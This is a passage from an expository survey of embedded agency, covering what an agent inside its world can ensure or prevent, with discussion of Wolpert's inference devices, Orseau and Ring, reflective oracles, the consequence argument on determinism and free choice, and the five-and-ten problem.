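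If the goal can be achieved at all, it is only because Life destroys information. Paul Christiano observed that our own physics seems to be reversible, and that in a reversible world the task would be impossible on average. A counting argument shows why:

1. In a reversible automaton, different starting grids always lead to different later grids.
2. With the corner pattern fixed, there are $2^{10^{60}-10^{40}}$ ways to fill the rest, so there are equally many final grids.
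3. If up to 1 per cent of the cells may be wrong, only about $2^{0.08 \times 10^{60}}$ grids resemble the face.
4. Nearly all the surroundings must therefore lead to something else, whatever is in the corner.

An agent in a reversible world can succeed only under some assumption about its surroundings, such as that they are mostly empty. The umbrella example used the same kind of assumption, which restored the agent's control by ruling out the meteor.

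Flint also proposed an "AI hypothesis", that any pattern able to impose a chosen simple shape on a region much larger than itself must do so by perception, cognition and action. Commenters gave good reasons to doubt this. One, itaibn0, argued that random Life looks much the same everywhere, so a cleaning strategy that works in one place should work across the grid. Finding the strategy might take great intelligence, but the pattern that carries it out could be a simple machine. Vanessa Kosoy added that the designer already knows the laws and the distribution of starting states, whereas an AI would have to learn them.

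Kosoy also referred to Dominik Janzing's idea of *physical universality*. A cellular automaton is physically universal if, for every finite region and every transformation of its contents, the surroundings can be set up so that the automaton carries out that transformation after a certain time. If the surroundings are the agent and the region is its environment, the agent can ensure any pattern in the region, whatever was there before. Luke Schaeffer constructed such an automaton in 2014. So strict guarantees are possible in some cellular automata, but here large surroundings control a small region, which is the reverse of Flint's question.

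Cellular automata therefore give a complete definition of what a region can ensure or prevent. But the definition applies to every region, including a patch of ash. All choices also occur before the first step, and after that the region only follows the rule.

### Choosing only the first program

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) starts from the same idea but adds probabilities and a goal. It builds up in two stages to a measure of intelligence for agents that are fully part of their environment.

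In the first stage, *space embedding*, the environment stores the agent's program and memory and can rewrite both, but a computer outside the world still runs the program. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program runs next. In this setting, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code, never rewards it and always rewards every other agent.

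In the second stage, *space-time embedding*, the environment also runs the program. The agent no longer needs a separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computing gets done. Orseau and Ring define the best agent by

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

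Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability of that content given everything that came before. The utility function $u$ gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The value $V$ is the expected weighted score over the whole future. The set $\Pi^{\tilde{l}}$ contains the programs of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits. Without this limit, the best first program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only to the first program, and later ones can be any length that the environment produces.

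In Orseau and Ring's Game of Life example, the agent starts as a square of cells, one part of which is its "heart". The score at each step is 1 while the heart survives and 0 after that. If successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a pattern whose heart certainly survives for exactly three steps has a value of 7/8. Gliders from outside the square may destroy the heart, so the best starting pattern might have to detect and avoid them.

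Orseau and Ring's earlier equations had the agent send an action and receive an observation. They dropped both from the final equation because an environment that can read and write the agent's memory doesn't need a separate channel for either. If the agent moves an arm, the environment is just responding, according to its laws, to some of the bits in the agent's memory. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the process that sets the first program, such as a team of programmers, exercises "genuine choice", but they note that the programmers are part of the environment too. The agent's boundary also becomes less distinct after the first step, and $\pi_t$ is then whatever part of the world the utility function scores.

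Orseau and Ring don't define ensuring or preventing, but their equation can supply a graded version. If all the weight is on one step, and the score is 1 when some property holds by that step and 0 otherwise, $V(\pi_1)$ is the probability of the property. Its maximum is the highest probability that any program of $\tilde{l}$ bits can give the property. If the maximum is 1, some first program ensures the property, except perhaps in histories with probability zero. Whoever picks the first program has this power, rather than the agent that results.

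The equation ranks programs from outside the world, so it doesn't address how an agent inside could reason about its own future. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises work on this question by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They studied agents that reason by formal logic and treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. With a naive design, such an agent may put off an important task for ever. It proves that its next version will do the task, so it sees no need to act now, and the next version reasons the same way. With other simple designs, the agent can't justify even plainly safe changes to its own program.

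### Devices that answer questions about their own world

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, assumes even less about the world. He starts with the set $U$ of all complete histories that the laws of physics allow, whatever those laws are. Any physical variable, such as the weather in London at noon tomorrow, has a definite value in each history, so it is a function on $U$.

An *inference device* is a pair of such functions, $X$ and $Y$. The *setup* $X$ includes how someone has prepared the device and which question they have asked it, and the *conclusion* $Y$ is the device's answer, $+1$ for yes or $-1$ for no. Both answers must occur somewhere in $U$. The device *infers* a variable $\Gamma$ if it can correctly answer every question of the form "Does $\Gamma$ have the value $\gamma$?":

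$$\forall \gamma\ \ \exists x\ \ \forall u \text{ with } X(u) = x: \quad Y(u) = +1 \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma.$$

The setup $x$ must occur in at least one history. Wolpert shows that observation, prediction and memory all fit this pattern.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories:

| History | Setup *X* | Answer *Y* | Variable Γ |
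|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | yes | 1 |
| *b* | 2 | no | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | no | 2 |

Under setup 1, which occurs in histories $a$ and $c$, the device answers the question "Is Γ equal to 1?" correctly in both. Under setup 2, which occurs only in history $b$, it correctly answers no to "Is Γ equal to 2?". The device therefore infers Γ. This definition of inference is lenient, since under setup 2 the device always answers no and Γ is never 2. Wolpert accepts that a device gets credit for an answer that is right by accident.

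Even by this lenient standard, every device fails to infer some variable. The proof uses the device's own answer as the variable:

1. Let $\Gamma = Y$, and ask whether $Y$ has the value $-1$, meaning "Is your answer no?".
2. To be right, the device must answer yes if its answer is no, and no if its answer is yes.
3. This would require $Y(u) = -Y(u)$, which is false in every history, so no setup works.

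The question can also be about the future. Suppose the device answers at eleven o'clock and leaves a lasting record of its answer. If someone asks it whether the record will show "no" at noon, the device will be wrong whatever it answers.

The device would fail however much computing power it had, even in a world that was neither chaotic nor random. It would still fail if its input included the right answer, or if it didn't have to reply until after the event. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong to think a vast enough intellect could predict the whole future, at least if the intellect is part of the universe it predicts.

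The same contradiction stops Garrabrant's agents from observing what they control. It has little effect on everyday forecasting, because the variable in the proof is the device's own answer. Wolpert also proves that for any single variable, some device infers it.

### Two devices that try to infer each other

Wolpert's other main theorem concerns two devices. He calls devices *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Cartesian frames make the same assumption about options and environment states. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion, and no two distinguishable devices can infer each other:

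1. If device 1 infers device 2, it has a setup $x_1$ for the question "Is your answer yes?". In every history with this setup, $Y_1 = Y_2$.
2. If device 2 infers device 1, it has a setup $x_2$ for the question "Is your answer no?". In every history with this setup, $Y_2 = -Y_1$.
3. Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history $Y_1 = Y_2 = -Y_1$, which is impossible.

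This is like a game of matching pennies in which both players are certain to win. Three devices can each infer the next in a circle, even if every pair of them is distinguishable. Four histories are enough for an example. The circle is impossible only if the setups of all three devices can vary independently.

Wolpert also considers devices that are sometimes wrong. He measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance, and averages it over the questions about the other device. If each device has two equally likely setups and the setups are independent, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. Both accuracies can be 1/2, for example if each device always answers one question correctly and guesses on the other. But if one device infers the second perfectly, the second does no better than chance.

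### Control without environment states

Wolpert defines a weaker and a stronger form of control. A device *semi-controls* a variable if, for each of the variable's values, some setup of the device occurs only in histories where the variable has that value. To *control* the variable, the device must also answer questions about it correctly. For every yes-or-no question about the variable's value and each of the two answers, some setup must ensure that the answer is true and that the device gives it.

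A setup ensures a property if every history with that setup has the property. For a variable with only two values, such as whether a lamp is on, semi-control is the same as being able both to ensure and to prevent the property, with setups as the options. Wolpert's theory therefore provides the definitions this section needs without using environment states. The definitions work even when some choices exclude others, as when two people share a room with one chair, a case that is awkward for Cartesian frames.

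A device can semi-control its own conclusion, for instance if one setup makes the conclusion yes and another makes it no. It can't control its conclusion in the full sense, because control implies inference and no device can infer itself. For the same reason, two distinguishable devices can't control each other.

However, Wolpert's definitions do not distinguish control from correlation. Pushing a barometer's needle down does not cause a storm, but suppose that in every history in $U$, a certain barometer reads low exactly when a storm follows. If a device's setup includes the barometer's reading, the low setup occurs only in histories with a storm and the high setup only in histories without one, so the device semi-controls the storm. If the setup also includes a question, "storm?" or "calm?", and the device always answers correctly, then by these definitions it fully controls the storm.

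The definition has this result because it considers only which histories are possible. If $U$ contained a history in which someone pushes the needle down and the weather stays calm, the device would not have control, but $U$ contains no such history. In his 2017 paper, Wolpert criticises standard models of knowledge for implying that a rock on the moon could "know" whether it is in sunlight, although it can't answer questions. His own definition of control needs a similar restriction on what counts as a setup.

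### Finding the agent among the computations

In *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy tries to derive the agent's place in the world instead of letting the modeller choose a region or a setup. Hypotheses in this framework cover both the physical state of the world and the results of computations. For example, a hypothesis might include the claim that a pocket calculator's display shows the product of 7 and 8. The agent can be uncertain about both the product and the display.

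The theory is called "infra-Bayesian" because a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, not just a single one, for cases where the agent has no basis for exact probabilities. The agent judges each policy by how it does under the worst distribution in the set.

The *bridge transform* is a mathematical operation that determines which computations the physical world runs under such a hypothesis. Roughly, the world runs a computation if the physical state would have been different had the computation given a different result. For example, a calculator runs the multiplication 7 times 8 because it would have shown 54 if the product had been 54. A rock next to the calculator does not run the multiplication, because it would have been the same whatever the product was.

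The agent knows its own program, so it can use the same test to find itself. It is wherever the physical state depends on what its program would do after a certain series of observations, which may be in several places. If two robots run the same program and have the same experiences, both count as the agent, and a different decision by the program would change what both of them do. Emmy, the embedded agent in Demski and Garrabrant's comparison, can therefore tell whether she controls one body or two without anyone first drawing a boundary around her.

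Kosoy's theory is about which policy to choose, but it can also be used to define what an agent can ensure. The options are the policies that the agent's program might follow. A policy ensures a property under a hypothesis if, supposing the program follows that policy, the property has probability 1 in every distribution the hypothesis allows. This resembles the graded guarantees of Kroupa and Teheux, with the worst distribution in place of the worst environment state. The definition relies on sensible answers about what would happen if a program gave a result that it does not actually give.

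The theory also places an odd restriction on what agents can want. An agent's losses depend on which computations run and what they produce, but the agent can't treat an extra computation running as bad in itself. It therefore couldn't object to a simulation of someone in pain merely because the simulation was running.

### Predicting oneself as part of the universe

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues propose agents that also begin with hypotheses about whole universes, each containing the agent itself. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the agent's actions and perceptions together, as one sequence. The agent updates its weights for the universes by Bayes' rule after each perception and each of its own actions.

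A small calculation shows how this affects choice. Suppose that an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma and gives equal weight to two universes. In one, the other player is a twin who always makes the same choice. In the other, the other player tosses a fair coin. The agent also thinks that it is equally likely to cooperate or betray in either universe. If it cooperates, the chance that the other player does too is

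$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

If the agent betrays, the chance that the other player cooperates is only 1/4. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual betrayal, 4 for betraying a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a betrayer. The expected payoff is then $\tfrac{3}{4} \times 3 = 2.25$ for cooperating and $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 = 1.75$ for betraying. The agent therefore cooperates, and it would do so with any weight above one third on the twin universe.

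The main results depend on a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's hypotheses include the universe it inhabits. Its predictions then converge on the true probabilities, even if the other agents keep learning and changing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of other agents. They also define an *embedded equilibrium*, which uses the real similarities between agents instead of the agents' beliefs about them.

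A grain of truth is difficult to guarantee because the true universe contains the agent, and the agent is reasoning about every universe on its list. A universe containing AIXI is not on AIXI's list, because the list contains only computable environments and no computer can run AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues use *reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein and others introduced in 2015, to solve this problem. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program can consult the same oracle.

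Such an oracle avoids Wolpert's contradiction by answering some questions at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer. But if it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. The oracle is right about the probability but can't predict the output. Wolpert's theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns devices that are always right about what happens.

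Reflective oracles let the agents consider every computable universe as well as universes that contain agents like themselves. The agents give more weight to simpler universes. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under these weights an agent's own behaviour always carries some information about its environment. The belief that similar agents act alike therefore follows from the preference for simplicity.

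These agents are even less realistic than Orseau and Ring's, whose programs the environment has to run with its own resources. No computer can carry out the full procedure, so it doesn't explain how Emmy could reason about a world larger than herself. The procedure describes an ideal standard for agents that predict themselves and one another.

The theory also doesn't define what an agent can ensure or prevent. Its central quantity is the probability of an outcome given an action, which measures how strongly the action is evidence for the outcome, not whether it causes it. Suppose two twins are certain to act alike. Under Wolpert's definition, the first twin can ensure that the second cooperates, because the second cooperates in every possible history in which the first does. In a Cartesian frame that places the second twin in the environment, the first can neither ensure nor prevent the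 second's cooperation, because the frame includes worlds in which their choices differ. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can cooperate without choosing between these answers, because they need only the conditional probabilities.

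## Whether free choice can be assumed at the start

Game forms and Cartesian frames both start with a set of options and assume that the agent could choose any of them. But if the world is deterministic, its complete state at one time and the laws of nature together allow only one future. The past and the laws then already exclude every option except the one the agent will take. In a matrix with two rows, one for each option, one row would describe something that cannot happen.

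Rohin Shah accepts this limit. He writes that because a frame treats choice as fundamental, it "cannot be directly applied to deterministic physical laws" and instead models what agency looks like "from the inside". In a comment on *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant raises a related problem about logical uncertainty. Someone who hasn't yet multiplied 17 by 24 may regard both 398 and 408 as possible answers, but 398 contradicts arithmetic. If an agent is a deterministic program, its decision on a given input is also a mathematical fact, so a world where it decides differently on that input is contradictory too. Frames still include such worlds as legitimate objects. Garrabrant calls connecting frames with logical uncertainty "a major open problem".

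### The consequence argument

Philosophers were debating determinism and choice long before Cartesian frames were introduced. In his *consequence argument* (1983), Peter van Inwagen concludes that if determinism is true, nobody has a choice about anything. Our acts would then follow from the remote past and the laws of nature, and nobody has a choice about either.

The formal version uses an operator $N$, where $Np$ means "$p$, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether $p$". It also uses two rules, in which $p \supset q$ means that $p$ is false or $q$ is true:

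- *Alpha*: if $p$ is logically necessary, then $Np$.
- *Beta*: if $Np$ and $N(p \supset q)$, then $Nq$.

Let $P_0$ be the complete state of the world before anyone had any choices, $L$ the laws of nature, and $P$ any truth, such as that a certain person is now sitting down. The box $\Box$ stands for logical necessity. Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, sets out the argument in seven steps:

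1. $\Box((P_0 \mathbin{\&} L) \supset P)$, from determinism.
2. $\Box(P_0 \supset (L \supset P))$, which rearranges step 1.
3. $N(P_0 \supset (L \supset P))$, from step 2 by Alpha.
4. $NP_0$, the premise that nobody has a choice about the past.
5. $N(L \supset P)$, from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. $NL$, the premise that nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. $NP$, from steps 5 and 6 by Beta.

Since $P$ can be any truth, the person has no choice about sitting down. If the argument is sound, a frame that gives this person the options of sitting and standing misdescribes any deterministic world.

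### The coin nobody tossed

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample to the argument's reasoning. Suppose Sally could toss a fair coin but doesn't. The coin doesn't land heads, and she has no choice about that, because she could not have made it land heads. Likewise, she has no choice about its not landing tails. But she does have a choice about its landing neither way, because it would have landed heads or tails if she had tossed it.

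The case fits in a small frame:

| | Coin lands heads if tossed | Coin lands tails if tossed |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | heads | tails |
| Don't toss | untossed | untossed |

Two unpreventable properties can have a preventable conjunction. "Not heads" and "not tails" are each unpreventable, because no row consists entirely of heads or entirely of tails. Their conjunction, "neither heads nor tails", is preventable, because it is false throughout the row for tossing.

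This is a problem for Beta because Alpha and Beta together imply that if $Np$ and $Nq$, then $N(p \mathbin{\&} q)$. Since $p \supset (q \supset (p \mathbin{\&} q))$ is a logical truth, Alpha lets us put $N$ in front of it. Applying Beta with $Np$ and then with $Nq$ gives $N(p \mathbin{\&} q)$. Alpha seems secure, so the natural conclusion is that Beta is invalid. Gustafsson quotes a version by Erik Carlson that attacks Beta directly. Let $p$ be "the coin does not land heads" and $q$ be "the coin is not tossed". Then $p \supset q$ is false only if the coin lands tails, so $p$ and $p \supset q$ are both unpreventable, but Sally can prevent $q$ by tossing the coin.

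The counterexample relies on a view about conditionals. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, either the coin would have landed heads if Sally had tossed it, or it would have landed tails. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) shows that Beta is valid on this theory. The frame helps explain why. If the column for heads is the actual one, tossing the coin would have made "not heads" false, so in one sense Sally did have a choice about it. Beta can't fail within a single column, because if $p$ and $p \supset q$ hold in every row, so does $q$.

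But Sally would then have a choice about heads only in the sense that someone can open a safe by happening to dial the right combination. Whether the counterexample works therefore depends on whether there is a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, and on whether having a choice requires an option that works regardless of that fact.

### Repairing the argument

Van Inwagen responded by strengthening the operator. Gustafsson distinguishes a weak reading of $Np$, on which $p$ is true and nobody can act so that $p$ *would* be false, from a strong reading, on which nobody can act so that $p$ *might* be false. In a frame, $Np$ means that $p$ is true and unpreventable on the weak reading, and that $p$ is inevitable on the strong reading. "Not heads" satisfies only the weak reading, since the coin might have landed heads if Sally had tossed it.

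Beta is valid for inevitable properties, because if $p$ and $p \supset q$ hold everywhere in the matrix, so does $q$. Van Inwagen therefore adopted the strong reading. This makes the argument valid but its premises easier to deny, since he must now claim that the past and the laws are inevitable.

Gustafsson shows that the argument needs only one of these strong premises. If $p$ is inevitable and $p \supset q$ is unpreventable, then $q$ is unpreventable. In a frame, if some option prevented $q$, then $p$ would be true and $q$ false in every environment state in that option's row, so the option would also prevent $p \supset q$. A similar proof works if $p \supset q$ is inevitable and $p$ is merely unpreventable. It is therefore enough to assume that the past is inevitable and the laws are unpreventable, or the other way round.

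This matters most for people who hold a *Humean* view of laws, on which laws only summarise what happens. They can deny that the laws are inevitable, since on their view the laws might turn out differently whatever anyone does. Denying that the laws are unpreventable is harder, because it means claiming that someone can act so that the actual laws would be false. Gustafsson argues that if everything before the act is held fixed, nothing about the person explains why they would act differently, so the difference looks like chance. The person would also need the incredible ability to break a law of nature.

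In 1987, David Widerker proposed another repair, which replaces Beta with a weaker rule: if $p$ logically implies $q$, and nobody has a choice about $p$, then nobody has a choice about $q$. According to *Choices, conditionals, and necessity* (2020), McKay and Johnson's case does not refute this rule, and the rule makes the argument simpler. The rule holds in every frame, because an option that prevents $q$ also prevents anything that implies $q$. But the argument must now assume that nobody has a choice about the *conjunction* of the past and the laws, and the coin example shows that this doesn't follow from each being unpreventable.

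Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, defends a version based on possible worlds. He says that a person "has access to" the worlds with some property if the person can do something such that, if they did it, one of those worlds would be actual. This is close to the property being ensurable. For example, a darts player may have access to the worlds in which the dart hits the target, but not to those in which it hits the bull's-eye. Van Inwagen uses *might-world* for a world that might be actual if someone did something they are able to do. In a frame, these are the worlds in the matrix.

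He then assumes that every might-world has the same laws as the actual world and, at some moment, the same complete state. If determinism is true, only the actual world meets both conditions, so the matrix contains just one world and everything true is inevitable.

*Compatibilists*, who believe that free choice is compatible with determinism, have traditionally rejected one of these two assumptions. Some say that if a person had acted differently, the past would have been different, and others say that the laws would have been different. Van Inwagen does not expect to convince them. He also argues that each assumption is necessarily true if it is true, so an experiment could not settle the dispute. The disagreement is about which facts to hold fixed when listing what an agent can do, and in a frame the modeller decides this.

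### Determined does not have to mean inevitable

Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett would hold fewer facts fixed. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) reports that they contrast a "narrow method" of choosing the relevant possible worlds with a "broad method" that leaves some "wiggle room" around the actual world. On the broad method, an event can be determined without being inevitable.

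Suppose a driver sees a child in the road, brakes and stops in time. In a deterministic world, the state of the world a century earlier already settled that the car would stop. Given that exact past, only one entry of the driver's matrix could become actual. But an outcome is inevitable only if it occurs in every entry, and some entries are slightly different worlds in which the driver doesn't brake and the car hits the child. The car's stopping is therefore not inevitable, unlike the light of a lamp that stays on whatever anyone does with the switches.

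This is a good answer to fatalism, the view that braking is pointless because whatever will happen will happen anyway, but a weaker answer to the consequence argument. Van Inwagen can agree that the car stopped because the driver braked and still deny that the driver was able not to brake. List finds the broad method "somewhat ad hoc", and it does need a principle for how far the relevant worlds may differ from the actual one. Without one, someone could count almost any event as avoidable by including enough worlds.

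### Several futures in a deterministic world

List proposes that our best theory of human behaviour should decide which possibilities count. He distinguishes the world's physical state from its *agential state*, which describes people and their surroundings at the level of psychology. The physical state determines the agential state, but many physical states can correspond to the same agential one. A future is agentially possible at a given time if some possible agential history matches the actual one up to that time and then continues with that future. Two people could thus have the same psychological past but different physical pasts, and go on to do different things.

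Here is a toy example. Suppose that the complete physical state of a world is a string of three binary digits, and that each minute the laws move the leading digit to the end. Psychology can detect only the leading digit. The world's one inhabitant is sitting if it is 0 and standing if it is 1. If the person is sitting when this world begins, there are four possible physical histories:

| Physical state at the start | After one minute | After two minutes | What the person does |
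|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | sits, sits, sits |
| 001 | 010 | 100 | sits, sits, stands |
| 010 | 100 | 001 | sits, stands, sits |
| 011 | 110 | 101 | sits, stands, stands |

Each physical state has exactly one future, so the physical world is deterministic. At the agential level, all four histories begin the same way, and in two of them the person stands up after a minute. By List's definition, both standing up and staying seated are possible for the person.

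Ignoring physical detail doesn't always leave several futures open. After two minutes in this world, the person's behaviour has revealed all three digits, so only one agential future remains. List therefore claims only that a *suitable* mapping from physical to agential states makes the two levels compatible. A few days of behaviour would hardly reveal all the physical detail in a human body, but this leaves several futures open only if the hidden detail affects what the person does.

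The main objection is that only one of the four physical states is actual. Suppose it is 001. The person will then stay seated for the next minute, and the histories in which they stand up start from states that the world was never in. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) compares this to a video game in which two outcomes seem open to the player but the code can produce only one. A player who understood the code would conclude that they had never had a real alternative. According to this objection, List's extra futures come from physical details that psychology leaves out, and they count as genuine alternatives only if the physical past or the laws may vary, as traditional compatibilists openly say.

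Cartesian frames make the objection more precise. If we hold the exact physical past and the laws fixed, the frame's matrix contains one physical world. A coarser description of that matrix also contains one world, so leaving out detail adds no alternatives. List gets several futures because he also includes physical histories that start differently.

Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, objects that List's definition presupposes compatibilism, because it lets only the agential past limit what an agent can do. Birch describes each world by a pair of histories, one physical and one agential, and counts a pair as open to the agent only if both histories are open at their own levels. A version of the consequence argument then works for List's two levels, with the extra premise that the agent can't change how physical states determine agential ones. Birch concedes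 that a compatibilist can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the rule that connects the levels.

List would defend his definition by pointing out that psychology and decision theory, which are successful sciences, explain behaviour by treating people as having several options. He thinks we should take those options at face value, as we do the beliefs and desires these sciences refer to. *No Easy Compatibilism* replies that these sciences only need an option to be something that somebody cannot yet rule out.

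List's model shows that physical determinism is logically consistent with several possible futures at the agential level, but not that the agent chooses between them. In the example, the hidden digits determine whether the person stands up, and nobody chose the digits. A roulette wheel also has several possible futures if its description leaves out the exact speed of the ball. As Anthony Kenny argued, ability is more than possibility, so List needs psychology to establish both that several futures are open and that the agent chooses between them.

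Part of this dispute is empirical. If psychologists discovered laws that predicted every action from a person's agential history, only one agential future would be possible, and List's defence would fail by his own standard. No discovery in psychology could show whether the physical past should also count in deciding which futures are possible.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

An agent making a decision has to compare its options whether or not determinism is true, so it needs to know what would happen if it took an option it will in fact reject. In Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, an agent gets this wrong because it can prove things about its own program.

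The agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. It is a deterministic program that knows its own code, and it knows that it will receive whichever it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get $x$ dollars, and if I take the ten, I get $y$ dollars". If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

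This seems safe, since the correct values are $x = 5$ and $y = 10$. But let $S$ be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten, I get 0 dollars".

1. Suppose that $S$ has a proof. With enough time to search, the agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent then gets 5 dollars, so what $S$ says about taking the five is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so what $S$ says about taking the ten is also true.
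4. Therefore, if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true. The agent's proof system can establish this by going through the same steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a proof system of this kind that can prove "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.
6. So $S$ does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

The agent has not made a logical mistake. In formal logic, "If I take the ten, I get 0 dollars" is true because the agent never takes the ten. But the agent needed to know what would happen if it did take the ten, and as a claim about that, the sentence is false.

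A Cartesian frame avoids this problem because the modeler has already written "10 dollars" in the row for taking the ten. An embedded agent has to work out the rows itself, from facts about a world that includes its own program. Once those facts imply that it won't take the ten, they also imply every statement of the form "if I take the ten, then…".

One known patch makes the agent immediately do anything it proves it will not do. If its proof system is reliable, the agent can then never prove in advance that it will leave the ten, because finding such a proof would make it take the ten. This blocks the argument above, but it doesn't explain in general what would happen if a program gave an output that it doesn't give. A solution would have to define such conditionals so that taking the ten yields 10 dollars here, and so that the results are also sensible in harder cases, such as when other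 agents run the same program.

### Actions that an agent never takes

Agents that predict themselves with probabilities don't rely on proofs of this kind, but they have a similar difficulty, because the probability of an outcome given an action is undefined if the action has probability zero.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, study what this means for models of an agent's surroundings. An unrestricted environment model predicts what the agent would observe after any sequence of actions. A joint model predicts only the actions and observations that actually occur when a particular agent interacts with its environment. To get a prediction about the environment from the joint model, we divide one probability by another:

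$$\Pr(o \mid a, h) = \frac{\Pr(a, o \mid h)}{\sum_{o'} \Pr(a, o' \mid h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is an action and $o$ is an observation. If the agent never takes action $a$ after history $h$, the fraction is 0/0, so there is no prediction. Baltieri and colleagues mark these cases with a special symbol, which also replaces all later observations. If the agent follows a deterministic policy, each history has a prediction for only one action.

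Suppose an agent always leaves its lamp switch down and the lamp is always off. The lamp could be wired to the agent's switch alone, it could be the AND lamp, or it could be a lamp that never lights. The agent can ensure light only with the first lamp, though darkness is inevitable only with the lamp that never lights. Even an infinitely long record of this agent's behaviour would not show which lamp it has.

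A joint model can also be far simpler than an unrestricted one. In Baltieri and colleagues' example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, another leaves it alone, and the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit after each action. If readings are wrong one time in ten, $n$ matching readings since the last reset give odds of $9^n$ to 1 in favour of that value. An unrestricted model must allow the agent to leave the bit alone indefinitely, so it needs infinitely many states to track these odds. But the agent in the example always resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice, so the joint model needs only five states. The environment model derived from it needs one more, for actions the agent never takes.

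A compact model can therefore predict everything an agent will experience without representing what the agent could have done. The unrestricted model also covers actions the agent doesn't take, but it contains information that this agent's behaviour cannot supply. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as a wiring diagram or another agent that uses the same switch.

The agent could also experiment by tossing a coin every evening to set its switch. It would then sometimes put the switch up, and its record would begin to show what each setting does. To treat the results as evidence about the option it didn't take, the agent has to assume that the coin is independent of the other switch. In a deterministic world, the past settles the coin toss too, so this independence is an extra assumption. The agent can partly test it by checking whether the tosses correlate with anything it measured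 beforehand. An agent that faces a decision only once can't experiment this way, so it has to base any prediction about the option it rejects on general laws or on cases it judges to be similar.

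## Whether the line around an agent is a fact or a convention

Suppose a person either pushes a light switch with a stick or doesn't. The stick is either sound or cracked, and the light comes on only if the person pushes with a sound stick. If the stick is part of the environment, this is the AND lamp again, and the person can prevent light but not ensure it. If the stick is part of the agent, the agent has four options, the environment has one state, and the agent controls the light completely.

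The second frame treats the soundness of the stick as something the agent chooses. This looks suspicious, but people treat their own arms in much the same way, and arms can fail too. Conventionalists think nothing in the world makes either line the right one, while realists think at least some lines mark a difference that experiments can detect.

### Four choices behind one verdict

On the side of convention, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of commitments made beforehand. They use a definition drawn largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), under which a system has agency if it is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a choice.

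The first choice is where to draw the agent's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of what the person uses to act and perceive.

The second condition separates a bird, which is the source of its own wingbeats, from a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. In a causal model, this distinction depends on which variables the modeler chooses, so the choice can change whether something counts as an agent.

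Goals are even easier to find. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have long known that a "goal" under which all outcomes are equally good fits any behaviour, so they need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to pick out a meaningful one.

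Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold, so its output responds to its input. But its rule never changes, so it doesn't adapt if only changes of rule count.

The boundary is the weakest of the four cases. A person with a stick weighs more than the person alone, but that doesn't make weight a convention, because these are two objects with two weights. Abel and colleagues accept that choosing a boundary may differ in kind from the other choices, and say that their argument doesn't depend on it alone. The other three cases show that judging agency requires a standard, but not that the standard is "arbitrary", as the paper repeatedly calls it. Doctors also have to choose the temperature at which a fever begins, and some choices predict illness much better than others.

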